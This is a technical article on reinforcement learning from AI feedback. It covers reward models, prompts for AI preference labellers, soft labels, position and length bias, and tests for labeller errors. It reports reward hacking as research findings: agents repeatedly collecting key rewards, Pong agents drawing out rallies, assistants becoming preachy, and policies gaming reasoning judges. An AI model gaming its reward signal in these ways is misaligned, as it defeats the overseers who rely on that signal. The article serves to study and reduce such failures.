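# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: language models as preference labellers, and the effect of their errors

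## What AI feedback is and what it replaces

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a machine-learning system on a language model's judgements. The language model compares two of the system's outputs, such as two answers to a question or two positions in a game, and picks the one it judges better. Thousands of these choices stand in for a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLAIF a default method in post-training, the stage that turns a language model pretrained on text into a usable assistant.

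### Rewards written by hand

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses each action using a policy, now usually a neural network, and a reward function determines the reward. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward, often counting later rewards slightly less than early ones. In Lambert's simplest example, the agent is a thermostat that observes the room temperature and can turn a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but after enough episodes it learns to heat a cold room.

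That reward takes one line to write, but a useful reward is harder to write for even a slightly harder task. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small grid worlds. In one of these, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a goal, and the starting positions change in every episode. The standard reward for this task is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.99 × n/n_max for success, where n is the number of steps the agent took and n_max is the limit. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 40 earns about 0.60. An agent that opens the door but then runs out of time earns 0, the same as one that never finds the key.

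Researchers call such a reward sparse. An agent with a random policy has to complete the entire sequence by chance before it gets any signal. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) use the same example of a key and a door. A person knows from common sense that keys are useful, but an agent that finds its first key has no such knowledge. They ran their experiments in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. When the only reward was for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on that reward never succeeded, even with a standard bonus for exploring.

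The obvious repair is to add small rewards for the steps in between, one for the key and one for the door. But if the agent can collect the key reward more than once, its best plan may be to drop the key and pick it up again until time runs out. This is reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the reward function for a higher return and behaves in a way its designer did not want. (Potential-based shaping, one form of extra reward, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but somebody still has to decide how good each state is.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the problem more generally. Training maximises a reward that is a proxy for a utility nobody observes, which tends to lead to behaviour whose utility the proxy overestimates. A proxy can therefore fail badly even if it is accurate on average.

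For some goals, there is no formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, ask how one would write a reward for a "versatile" negotiator. Most readers can recognise a good summary of a long post, but there is no formula for that either.

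### Comparisons in place of a formula

Christiano and colleagues built their method on that ability to recognise. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and marked which clip was better, or that the two were equal, or that they could not compare them. The team asked for comparisons rather than ratings on a scale because people gave comparisons much more consistently. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give scores that fitted these judgements, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the scores. These processes ran at the same time, so people kept judging new clips of the agent's latest behaviour. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well across a set of simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a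 simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose a scores 1.1 more than b. Then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that the labeller will prefer a about three times out of four. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 1.1 and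 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101.1 and 100. Because the comparisons don't determine the scale's zero point, Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero before using them as the agent's rewards.

Training then looks for the scores under which the actual labels are least surprising. For each label the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

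and the reward model adjusts its scores to bring the average down. At a gap of 1.1, a label that favours a costs about 0.29 and a label that favours b costs about 1.39. If the labeller judges this pair four times and picks a three times, the total loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, which is 1.1 again. Nothing in the formula asks whether a label is true. Every label pulls on the scores, and one that contradicts what the model has learned so far pulls hardest: at this gap, three times as hard as one that agrees.

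Christiano and colleagues allowed for unclear or mistaken judgements even with human labellers. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Without this adjustment, the formula would give such mistakes a probability near zero when the difference is large.

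A learned reward is still a proxy, and agents can hack it too. When the team collected labels only at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence.

Lambert describes a simplified form of this procedure for language models. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the reward model gives that response one score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. Because the policy starts as a capable model, training is also designed to preserve what it can already do. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting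 model, which also limits how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### The same pipeline with a different labeller

In RLAIF, a language model gives the preference labels instead of a human, and the scores, the loss and the reinforcement learning stay the same. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, an AI's probability of preferring one response to another replaces a human's. The important questions are then how well the AI's probability approximates the human's, and how the AI's biases affect the later stages of training.

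The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm, and wrote 16 short principles. In a preparatory stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The team then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. For the reinforcement learning stage, this new model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate model received the conversation, one principle, and the responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label, so a doubtful case could count as 0.6 to 0.4 rather than all or nothing.

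The reward model in that experiment learned from 182,831 comparisons of this kind and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the founding example of RLAIF used both AI and human feedback. The experiment also produced a clear case of reward hacking. Models trained for too long became preachy and added stock reassurance to their responses to most hostile prompts, telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

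Bai and colleagues did not isolate the effect of changing the labeller. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study that first appeared in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels for the same tasks. Human raters liked the resulting policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue.

A parallel line of work applied the idea to agents. Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 as the reward function. A small program turned the outcome of a game or negotiation into text, and GPT-3 classified whether it fitted the user's description of what they wanted. The result became a reward of 1 or 0, so the method needed no comparisons or separate reward model. Klissarov and colleagues used comparisons instead. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rank pairs of the short messages that the game NetHack prints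 about events. They trained a reward model on these rankings with the loss given above, then used its scores to reward an agent as it played. The agent made progress on the deeper dungeon levels where the other agents had stayed at zero.

For robots, *RL-VLM-F* (2024) used images instead of text. A vision-language model, which takes both images and words as input, first describes how well each of two images meets a written goal, then turns that description into a preference label. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) labelled previously recorded data in the same way, dropping every pair in which the model found no discernible difference.

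The two uses share their mathematics but differ in ways that affect what a wrong label can do.

| | Training a language model | Training an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the labeller compares | Two responses to one prompt | Two states of one task, as text or images |
| Typical question | Which response is better? | Which state is closer to the goal? |
| Policy at the start | A capable pre-trained model | Usually random |
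| When the reward arrives | Once, for the whole response | At each step, for the state the agent is in |
| Standard for checking labels | Usually human opinion | Sometimes a known correct order |

A response that the reward model overrates receives an inflated score once per attempt, while an agent in an overrated state can keep receiving inflated rewards for as long as it stays there.

### Three ways for a label to go wrong

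In the locked-door grid, Lin and colleagues sampled pairs of consecutive states, described them and the task in words, and had a language model rank the states by progress towards the goal. For example, in state A the agent might have no key and stand two squares from the key and six from the goal. One step later, in state B, it is three squares from the key and five from the goal, with the locked door still in the way. State A is better because the agent needs the key to get through the door.

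A labeller that prefers B has made a ranking error, meaning it has put the worse item first. Which item is worse always depends on a standard. In the grid, the standard is the route the agent actually has to take. For two summaries, it is normally a person's opinion, which another person may not share.

A hallucination is a statement that the material does not support. For instance, the labeller might write that the agent in state B has already unlocked the door when the description does not mention this. A labeller is inconsistent when its labels conflict with each other, as when it picks A and then picks B after being given the same two descriptions in the opposite order or in different words.

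These faults often occur together, but they need not. If the labeller contradicts itself about a pair that has a right answer, at least one of its labels is wrong. A consistent labeller can also be wrong. One that measures progress by straight-line distance to the goal will wrongly choose B every time, in either order and under any wording. Another labeller may correctly choose A, but on the false premise that the agent is holding a key. The loss depends only on the label, so the false premise does no harm here, though on some other pair it probably will. Bai and colleagues found something similar in the critiques their largest model wrote of its own answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

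Inconsistency is also easier to detect than ranking error. Checking for ranking errors requires an answer key. Using the grid's answer key, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that the small model Llama-3 8B ranked 54% of the locked-door pairs correctly, little better than chance, while GPT-4 ranked 98% correctly. Most tasks worth using RLAIF for have no answer key, since a task with one wouldn't need the AI's labels. Inconsistency can be detected without one by asking the model about the same pair twice, so Lin and colleagues use it as an approximation to ranking error.

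That works to the extent that a labeller's mistakes are random. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. If that is right, the approximation works least well for AI labels, where it would be most useful. Contradictory labels on a pair partly cancel in the loss and draw the two scores together. The straight-line labeller's mistakes are all in the same direction, so each repetition widens the gap between the scores in favour of walking away from the key.

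## Asking a language model for preference labels

A labeller that measures progress by straight-line distance might do better if its instructions mentioned the locked door. Whoever collects the labels chooses this wording, the order of the two items, whether the model writes an explanation before its answer, and how to turn its output into a number.

### The four parts of the prompt

Lee and colleagues built each prompt from four parts, and Lin and colleagues later used the same four for agents. A preamble describes the task and the standard for judging. Worked examples may follow. Then comes the pair to label, and finally a short ending for the model to complete. For the locked-door grid, with the agent two squares from the key in one state and three in the other, a full prompt could look like this:

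```
[Preamble]
An agent moves one square at a time on a grid and has to reach the
goal. A locked door blocks the way. The agent can open it only while
carrying the key. You will read two states of the same grid. Choose
the state from which the agent needs fewer steps to reach the goal.
Use only the facts in the descriptions.
```

[Example]
State 1: The agent has the key. The door is locked. The agent is four
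squares from the door and nine squares from the goal.
State 2: The agent has the key. The door is locked. The agent is three
squares from the door and eight squares from the goal.
Reason: With the key in hand, the agent must go to the door next, and
it is nearer to the door in state 2.
Better state: 2

[Pair to label]
State 1: The agent does not have the key. The door is locked. The agent
is two squares from the key and six squares from the goal.
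State 2: The agent does not have the key. The door is locked. The agent
is three squares from the key and five squares from the goal.

[Ending]
Better state:
```

The words in square brackets label the parts and are not part of the model's input. The text stops after "Better state:", so the next token (a word or piece of a word) should be "1" or "2". The right answer is 1.

The preamble has to state the right standard for the task. Lin and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward without falling over, and their prompt asked the language model to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. Labels from the weaker language models encouraged the robot to go faster rather than simply to move forward, and the team suspects that this hurt training. Such a label can be correct for the question in the prompt but still rank the two states wrongly for the task.

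The answer format needs care too. For harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues asked the labeller to pick the more harmful response, so the chosen response is the one to reject. Lin and colleagues asked whether the transition from the first state to the second was good. In their worked example, "yes" means that the second state is better, but their explanation of the format gives the opposite meaning. A program that followed the explanation would reverse every label. The yes-or-no format also makes it harder to check for order effects, because swapping the states changes the question to one about the reverse transition, and some transitions, such as unlocking a door, may not be reversible.

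### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get a label is to take the answer the model writes. Lee and colleagues instead used the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", as Bai and colleagues had with "A" and "B", and rescaled them to add up to one. If "1" gets 54%, "2" gets 36% and all other tokens share the remaining 10%, dividing by 90% gives a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4. The written answer would be "1", the same as for a pair where the model gives "1" a probability of 99%.

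The difference matters once a reward model learns from the labels. With a soft label p for item a, the loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

which is lowest when the gap r(a) − r(b) equals log(p/(1 − p)). That is about 0.4 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. A hard label of 1 has no such resting point, since widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more. A wrong label therefore does less harm if the labeller was unsure of it. Soft labels offer no such protection against a labeller that is confidently wrong.

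Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much information is lost by using only the judge's written judgment. They used four language models as judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two benchmarks of answer pairs where the preferred answer is known. Averaging over the possible judgments, weighted by probability, was more accurate than taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons. They did not train any policies on the resulting labels.

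### Both orders, and the option of a tie

Language models tend to favour an item because of its position in the prompt, and smaller models do so more. The standard remedy is to ask twice, swapping the items the second time, and average the two soft labels. For example, if the labeller gives item A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the averaged label for A is 0.65.

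Averaging the two probabilities gets the direction of the preference right if position shifts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant amount, but it makes the label less confident than it should be. In the example, the log-odds are 2.2 and −0.4. Their midpoint is 0.9, so the label would have been about 0.71 without the shift. If the shift varies with the content of the items, it may not cancel.

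The timing of the averaging also matters. In the example, the two written answers contradict each other, so combining them gives a tie and loses the fact that 0.9 is further from one half than 0.4. Wang and colleagues measured this effect with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which had to explain its choice and could also declare a tie. Deciding separately for each order and then combining the decisions gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while combining the probabilities before deciding gave 73.1%.

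Adding a "no preference" option to the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 74.2% with two options to 73.2%, and a five-point scale lowered it to 70.0%. The extra option adds little when the probabilities are available, because a soft label near 0.5 already expresses a tie. It is more useful when only the written answer is available, since a forced choice between two equally good items produces a preference that reflects no real difference. *RL-VLM-F* therefore let the labeller answer −1 when it was unsure or saw no difference, and discarded those pairs.

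Labelling a pair 0.5 pulls the two scores together, which is right if the items are equally good but wrong if one is better and the labeller couldn't tell which. Discarding the pair leaves the scores unchanged but wastes the query.

### Asking for reasons first

Lee and colleagues asked the model for reasons before reading its preference. They first replaced the ending of the prompt with a request to explain which summary was better. After the model wrote its explanation, they joined the original prompt, the explanation and the usual ending, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. In the grid prompt above, "Reason:" would replace "Better state:" in the first step.

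*RL-VLM-F* also separated the description from the label. The second prompt contained only the questions from the first and the model's written answers, without the images. Agents trained on these labels did better on three of four tasks than agents trained on labels from a single prompt. However, the model can't check the description against the images in the second step, so any omission or invented detail carries over into the label.

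Language models also invent reasons when labelling text. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a man worries about his girlfriend, who has not started college, and one summary clumsily mentions her "lack of college graduation". In its explanation, the labeller marked this summary down for wrongly stating that she had graduated, but the summary does not state this.

Asking for reasons also undermines soft labels, because once a model has argued for one answer, it usually assigns that answer nearly all the probability. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the probabilities when GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, chose between two answers on RewardBench. The average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasons and 0.002 with them, so the soft label was practically a hard one. Accuracy also fell, from 90.5% to 88.6%. The three smaller models they tested were more accurate with reasons,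 however, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68.6% to 74.2%.

### What the wording is worth

Lee and colleagues ran their prompt comparison in 2023 with the largest version of PaLM 2, a Google model far weaker than the labellers of 2026. The plain preamble more or less asked which response was better. For summaries, the detailed one defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions human raters receive. These are some of the results, as the percentage of labels that matched the human label:

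| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Plain, two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Plain, reasons first | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, reasons first | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8 | not tested | not tested |

Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the standard error of every figure is somewhat under one point and the smallest gaps mean little. No prompt was best on all three tasks. Examples helped only with harmlessness, and using eight made the results on summaries much worse. To check whether it had just picked a bad example, the team tried ten random ones, one at a time, with the plain prompt. The best only matched the result without an example. The team suggests that the model could already do the task without examples and that adding them interfered.

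The size of the labeller made a much bigger difference. On summaries, the large PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, the small version on 73.8% and the extra-small version on 62.7%, where chance agreement is 50%. Human labellers of this dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. But PaLM 2 was tested only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier, so the 78% figure doesn't show that the model had surpassed people.

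### Reasoning judges and rubrics

The explanations in these experiments were short, and the models had no special training in reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can reason at length before they answer, using the verdicts of a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. Comparing pairs of answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed with gpt-oss-120b 79.8% of the time when it answered immediately and 85.0% when it reasoned first. After training on the larger model's judgements, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%.

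Longer reasoning helped more. The team trained three judges to score single answers, using short, medium and long reasoning from the larger model. They measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement was 80 with about 43 tokens of reasoning, 86 with about 200 and 89 with about 980. Wang and colleagues' warning about reasons therefore seems to apply to brief explanations from ordinary models, and they say they did not test more extensive reasoning. However, high agreement with gpt-oss-120b does not guarantee agreement with people, and the policies in this study learned to game even the reasoning judges.

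A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt. It plays roughly the same role for a judge as the detailed preamble did for PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write rubrics for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. The smaller model's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 42 to 61. For a version already trained on gpt-oss-120b's judgements, agreement rose only from 88 to 90. Part of the first gain is to be expected, because gpt-oss-120b both wrote the rubrics and supplied the judgements used to measure agreement.

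*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics, without using human labels, made judges agree more with each other but not with people. The paper also cites 2026 work on essay scoring and instruction following, in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. Lee and colleagues found examples less helpful with PaLM 2.

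Agreement figures for judges with rubrics vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how agreement is tested. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model with a rubric template chose the same side as people on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs, and the judge scored most of the remaining pairs as ties. The pairs were easy, since people had given the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports 75–86% agreement on 100 single judgements, but the annotators could see the judge's label and reasoning before they decided, which may have biased them towards its label. Using a smaller judge during training left the policy's quality essentially unchanged, which suggests that a good rubric can partly compensate for a smaller labeller.

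### Scores and ratings instead of pairs

The labeller can also judge one item at a time. In direct scoring, as Lee and colleagues set it up, the prompt asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect) and the reward is

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(i) is the probability the labeller gives to score i, rescaled so that the ten add up to one. Suppose a summary gets 6 with probability 0.2, 7 with 0.5 and 8 with 0.3. Its score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. A second summary with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 gets 6.9. The written answer would be 7 for both. The last step rescales the score to run from −1 to 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36 if the mapping is linear.

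Written scores often tie. Wang and colleagues used a nine-point scale and found ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. The weighted score still picked the better answer in about 70% of these ties.

Direct scoring needs no reward model, which avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model is trained on responses that the policy generated before training, and the policy's new responses become less like them as it changes. With direct scoring, the labeller scores each new response, and in Lee and colleagues' tests the resulting policies did at least as well as those trained through a reward model. However, direct scoring requires a call to the labeller for every response during training. In the study of reasoning judges, which used a weighted score from 0 to 9, the judge used as many graphics processors as the policy's training.

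Comparing responses in pairs would have taken still more computation. That study sampled eight responses to each prompt, which gives eight scores but 28 possible pairs, and training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long. Which method is more accurate depends on the labeller. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o was more accurate when choosing between two answers (90.5%) than when scoring them separately (88.0%), while Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate scores (79.3% against 74.2%).

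For agents, the evidence on scores conflicts. *RL-VLM-F* compared its pairwise labels with a version that had the vision-language model score each image from 0 to 1, and the pairwise labels did better on all seven tasks. On the drawer-opening task, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero, probably because most of the scores were 0.

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for asking for ratings instead of comparisons. They argue that a comparison provides little information even though the model must process two items, and that a model comparing two equally bad attempts may invent a difference. Their method, ERL-VLM, asks for a rating such as Bad, Average or Good. For simulated kitchen tasks, the prompt defined Average as partly completing the task or taking a step that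 matters for the goal, such as bringing the target object into view. Training then adjusts the reward model until the total reward it predicts for a stretch of behaviour falls within the range for its rating.

With the same vision-language model and the same number of queries, ERL-VLM beat *RL-VLM-F* and the other methods that get rewards from such models on six of seven groups of tasks. On the kitchen tasks, which had only about 75 queries each, the pairwise method learned almost nothing. But ratings also have the drawer problem, because nearly every attempt early in training is rated Bad. Luu and colleagues had to balance the ratings in each training batch and use a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Ratings did worse without these changes, so the comparison doesn't show that switching to ratings is enough to improve results. Two rating classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole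 and three for opening a drawer, while four did worse on both.

### Turning states into text or images

A language model can read a summary directly, but it needs an agent's state converted into a form it can process. In Lin and colleagues' descriptions of a pole balanced on a cart, a state might be described as the pole leaning to the right by 0.1 radians and moving right. A program can easily fill in such sentences if it has the exact state.

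The facts included in the sentences affect the label. The grid prompt above includes the distance to the goal, which misleads a labeller that judges progress by straight-line distance. Leaving it out until the agent has the key would make the question easier. But the designer would first have to work out which distance matters at each stage, which is much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

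*RL-VLM-F* used images partly because no short description captures the shape of a crumpled cloth or a tangled rope. With images, the labelling step also doesn't need the simulator's exact measurements. However, a single image of the pole shows its angle but not which way it is moving, and the angle and direction of movement may support opposite labels.

Luu and colleagues found that single images were enough for simple tasks but often left out the context of tasks with several parts. For the kitchen, they gave the model a sequence of images and the names of the actions in between, such as picking something up or opening a door, and asked it to describe each change before rating it. They also had to tell the model that an object the robot has picked up appears near the bottom of the view.

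A labeller may focus on the wrong part of even a good image. For tasks with a robot arm, *RL-VLM-F* made the arm invisible in the simulator so that the labeller would focus on the drawer or the ball. The labels therefore cannot reflect whether the arm is about to grip the handle or is on the far side of the table.

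## The ways language models misjudge, and how to test for them

A labeller can pick the worse item even when the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes judgement errors, in which the model lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell which item is better, from biases, in which something irrelevant to quality, such as the order or length of the items, changes the label. A tester can find a bias without an answer key by changing the irrelevant feature and checking whether the label changes, but needs a known right answer to find a judgement error.

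### Invented and misattributed facts

The labeller that misread one summary as saying a girlfriend had graduated still chose the clearer of the two summaries. The invented fault counted against the summary that was already worse, so it probably did no harm. With a worked example in the prompt, the same labeller called that summary accurate and correctly noted that it never mentions she has yet to start college, but still rated the other summary higher.

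In a second, worse case from Lee and colleagues, someone has adopted kittens with a parasite and wants the adoption fee back. Summary 1 says the kittens have Giardia, which Lee and colleagues call a hallucination, and Summary 2 mentions only "parasite". When the labeller always wrote its most likely next word, it preferred Summary 1 and called it accurate. When it chose its words more randomly, it preferred Summary 2 because it "includes the information that the cats were diagnosed with Giardia". Only Summary 1 mentions Giardia, so this time the labeller's stated reason was a misattribution, and it also counted an unsupported detail as a merit.

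A language model can write an explanation that doesn't match the text it is judging, and the prompt can make this more or less likely. Klissarov and colleagues found that some prompts led Llama 2 to invent events that were not in the game messages, while telling it to be an honest and truthful judge kept it closer to the messages.

The direct test is to check each reason the judge gives against the items it judged, and give credit only when it identifies the right fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used this rule for answers that cite outdated documents. The judge had to name the outdated document and pick a reason from a fixed list. Picking incorrect content as the reason counted as a miss, because the actual fault was that a newer version had replaced the document.

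Missing reasons are harder to interpret. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played court judges and read an argument from counsel that contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but named and corrected it in only 9%. A prompt that spelled out their duty to correct such errors raised the correction rate to 25%. A labeller can therefore reach a sound verdict without mentioning the fault. The models may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record.

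### False statements in the responses

How well a judge notices false statements in the responses it ranks depends heavily on what it can check them against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found errors with and without the source text. Having the source reduced the share of an error-free answer's text that they marked as wrong from 73–80% to 25–57%. The strongest judge did worse without the source than a mid-tier judge did with it. On 1,100 claims that people had already checked, having the source reduced the share of supported claims wrongly flagged as errors from 43% to 15%.

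Other judges tend to be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were wrong solutions accepted as correct. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each response for ten required elements. 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong, and on average it credited a response with about half an element too many.

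A labeller that flags nearly everything, or accepts nearly everything, reaches the same verdict on both responses in a comparison, so its choice depends on something else, such as style. A tester can check for this by copying a good response, making one fact in the copy false, and asking the labeller which version is better. The false fact is the only difference, so a labeller that picks the altered copy, or picks each version about equally often over many such pairs, is not detecting it.

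### Not knowing the task

Before collecting labels, Klissarov and colleagues prompted two models to describe NetHack. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, described it as a first-person shooter. Llama 2's answer covered the randomly generated dungeon, the monsters and the final goal, the Amulet of Yendor, so the team used Llama 2.

A general question like this rules out a hopeless labeller, but it does not show that a model can apply what it knows. In one printed example, Llama 2 compares "There is a staircase up here", along with a helmet on the floor, with "It's solid stone". It prefers the staircase because it might lead deeper into the dungeon, although the staircase leads up. In another example, it takes "It's solid stone" to mean that the player is standing on a stone floor, when the game prints this message after the player walks into a wall. Neither mistake clearly made the label wrong,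 since a staircase and a helmet are arguably still better than a wall. But mistaking a staircase's direction could easily produce a wrong label when the choice is between a staircase up and a staircase down.

A better test therefore uses specific cases with known answers, in the same wording the labeller will see later. Twenty or thirty such questions are enough to find a gross misunderstanding before anyone pays for half a million labels.

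### Misreading an image

A vision-language model can apply the right criteria for a task and still misread the image. It may misjudge how far a drawer is open, or classify a gripper as touching a handle when the gripper is only in front of it. The resulting label looks the same as one from a model that read the scene correctly but judged it badly, so a single accuracy figure for image labels doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

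In a simulator, errors of perception are easy to separate from errors of judgement because the program knows the exact state. The tester can present the same comparison once as images and once as sentences filled in with the true positions. If the labeller gets the sentences right and the images wrong, the fault is in perception. If it gets both wrong, better images are unlikely to help. The tester can also ask factual questions about single images, such as whether the gripper is touching the handle. This is simplest with the two-step prompt from *RL-VLM-F*, where the model writes down what it sees before it chooses.

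A third check is to show the model the same image twice and ask which is better. If it consistently favours one position, the preference must come from the prompt, usually from the order of the options.

### Position bias

Lee and colleagues had the model label each pair of summaries in both orders, and counted how often it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary.

| Labeller | Same position both times | Position favoured in those pairs | Agreement with people |
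|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, large | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2, small | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2, extra-small | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

The first column alone cannot establish bias, because a labeller that tossed a coin for every answer would also choose the same position in half of all pairs. The 56% might therefore be noise, but coin tosses would not favour the second position 99% of the time.

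Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias is one reason why the smaller models agreed less with people. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that, after averaging the two orders, the label is no better than a coin toss on the pairs where the model contradicted itself. To reach the overall figures in the table, the models must then have agreed with people on about 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs. The gap between the largest and smallest model shrinks from 15 points to 5. (The averaged labels are probably somewhat better than a coin toss, which would widen the gap again.)

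The direction of position bias can differ between models. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured the earlier response in every answer format they tried, while the two smaller PaLM 2 models favoured the later one.

For some labellers, the order of the answers matters only in close cases. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports results for JEV, a judging model that gives a probability with each choice, on 27,367 pairs asked in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in about 9% of all pairs. It did so in 37% of the pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.5, and in essentially none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. If a labeller behaves like this, averaging the two orders loses very little information, because the labels that change were already near a tie.

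### Length, style and the labeller's own writing

Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer game messages. The effect can be severe when the longer answer is the worse one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better. On average the judges agreed with the human label 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers, and 72% of them scored below chance. On the easy part the median was 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on the adversarial part.

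The judges scored 48.3% before averaging. Averaging lowered that score because it removed the position bias, which had partly hidden the length bias. But across eight benchmarks, averaging raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%.

The judges had some of the information they needed to do better, but it was not reflected in their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human label from a judge's internal activations. It was right 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. In the case of FLAN-T5 and NetHack, by contrast, no better way of reading the answer would have helped.

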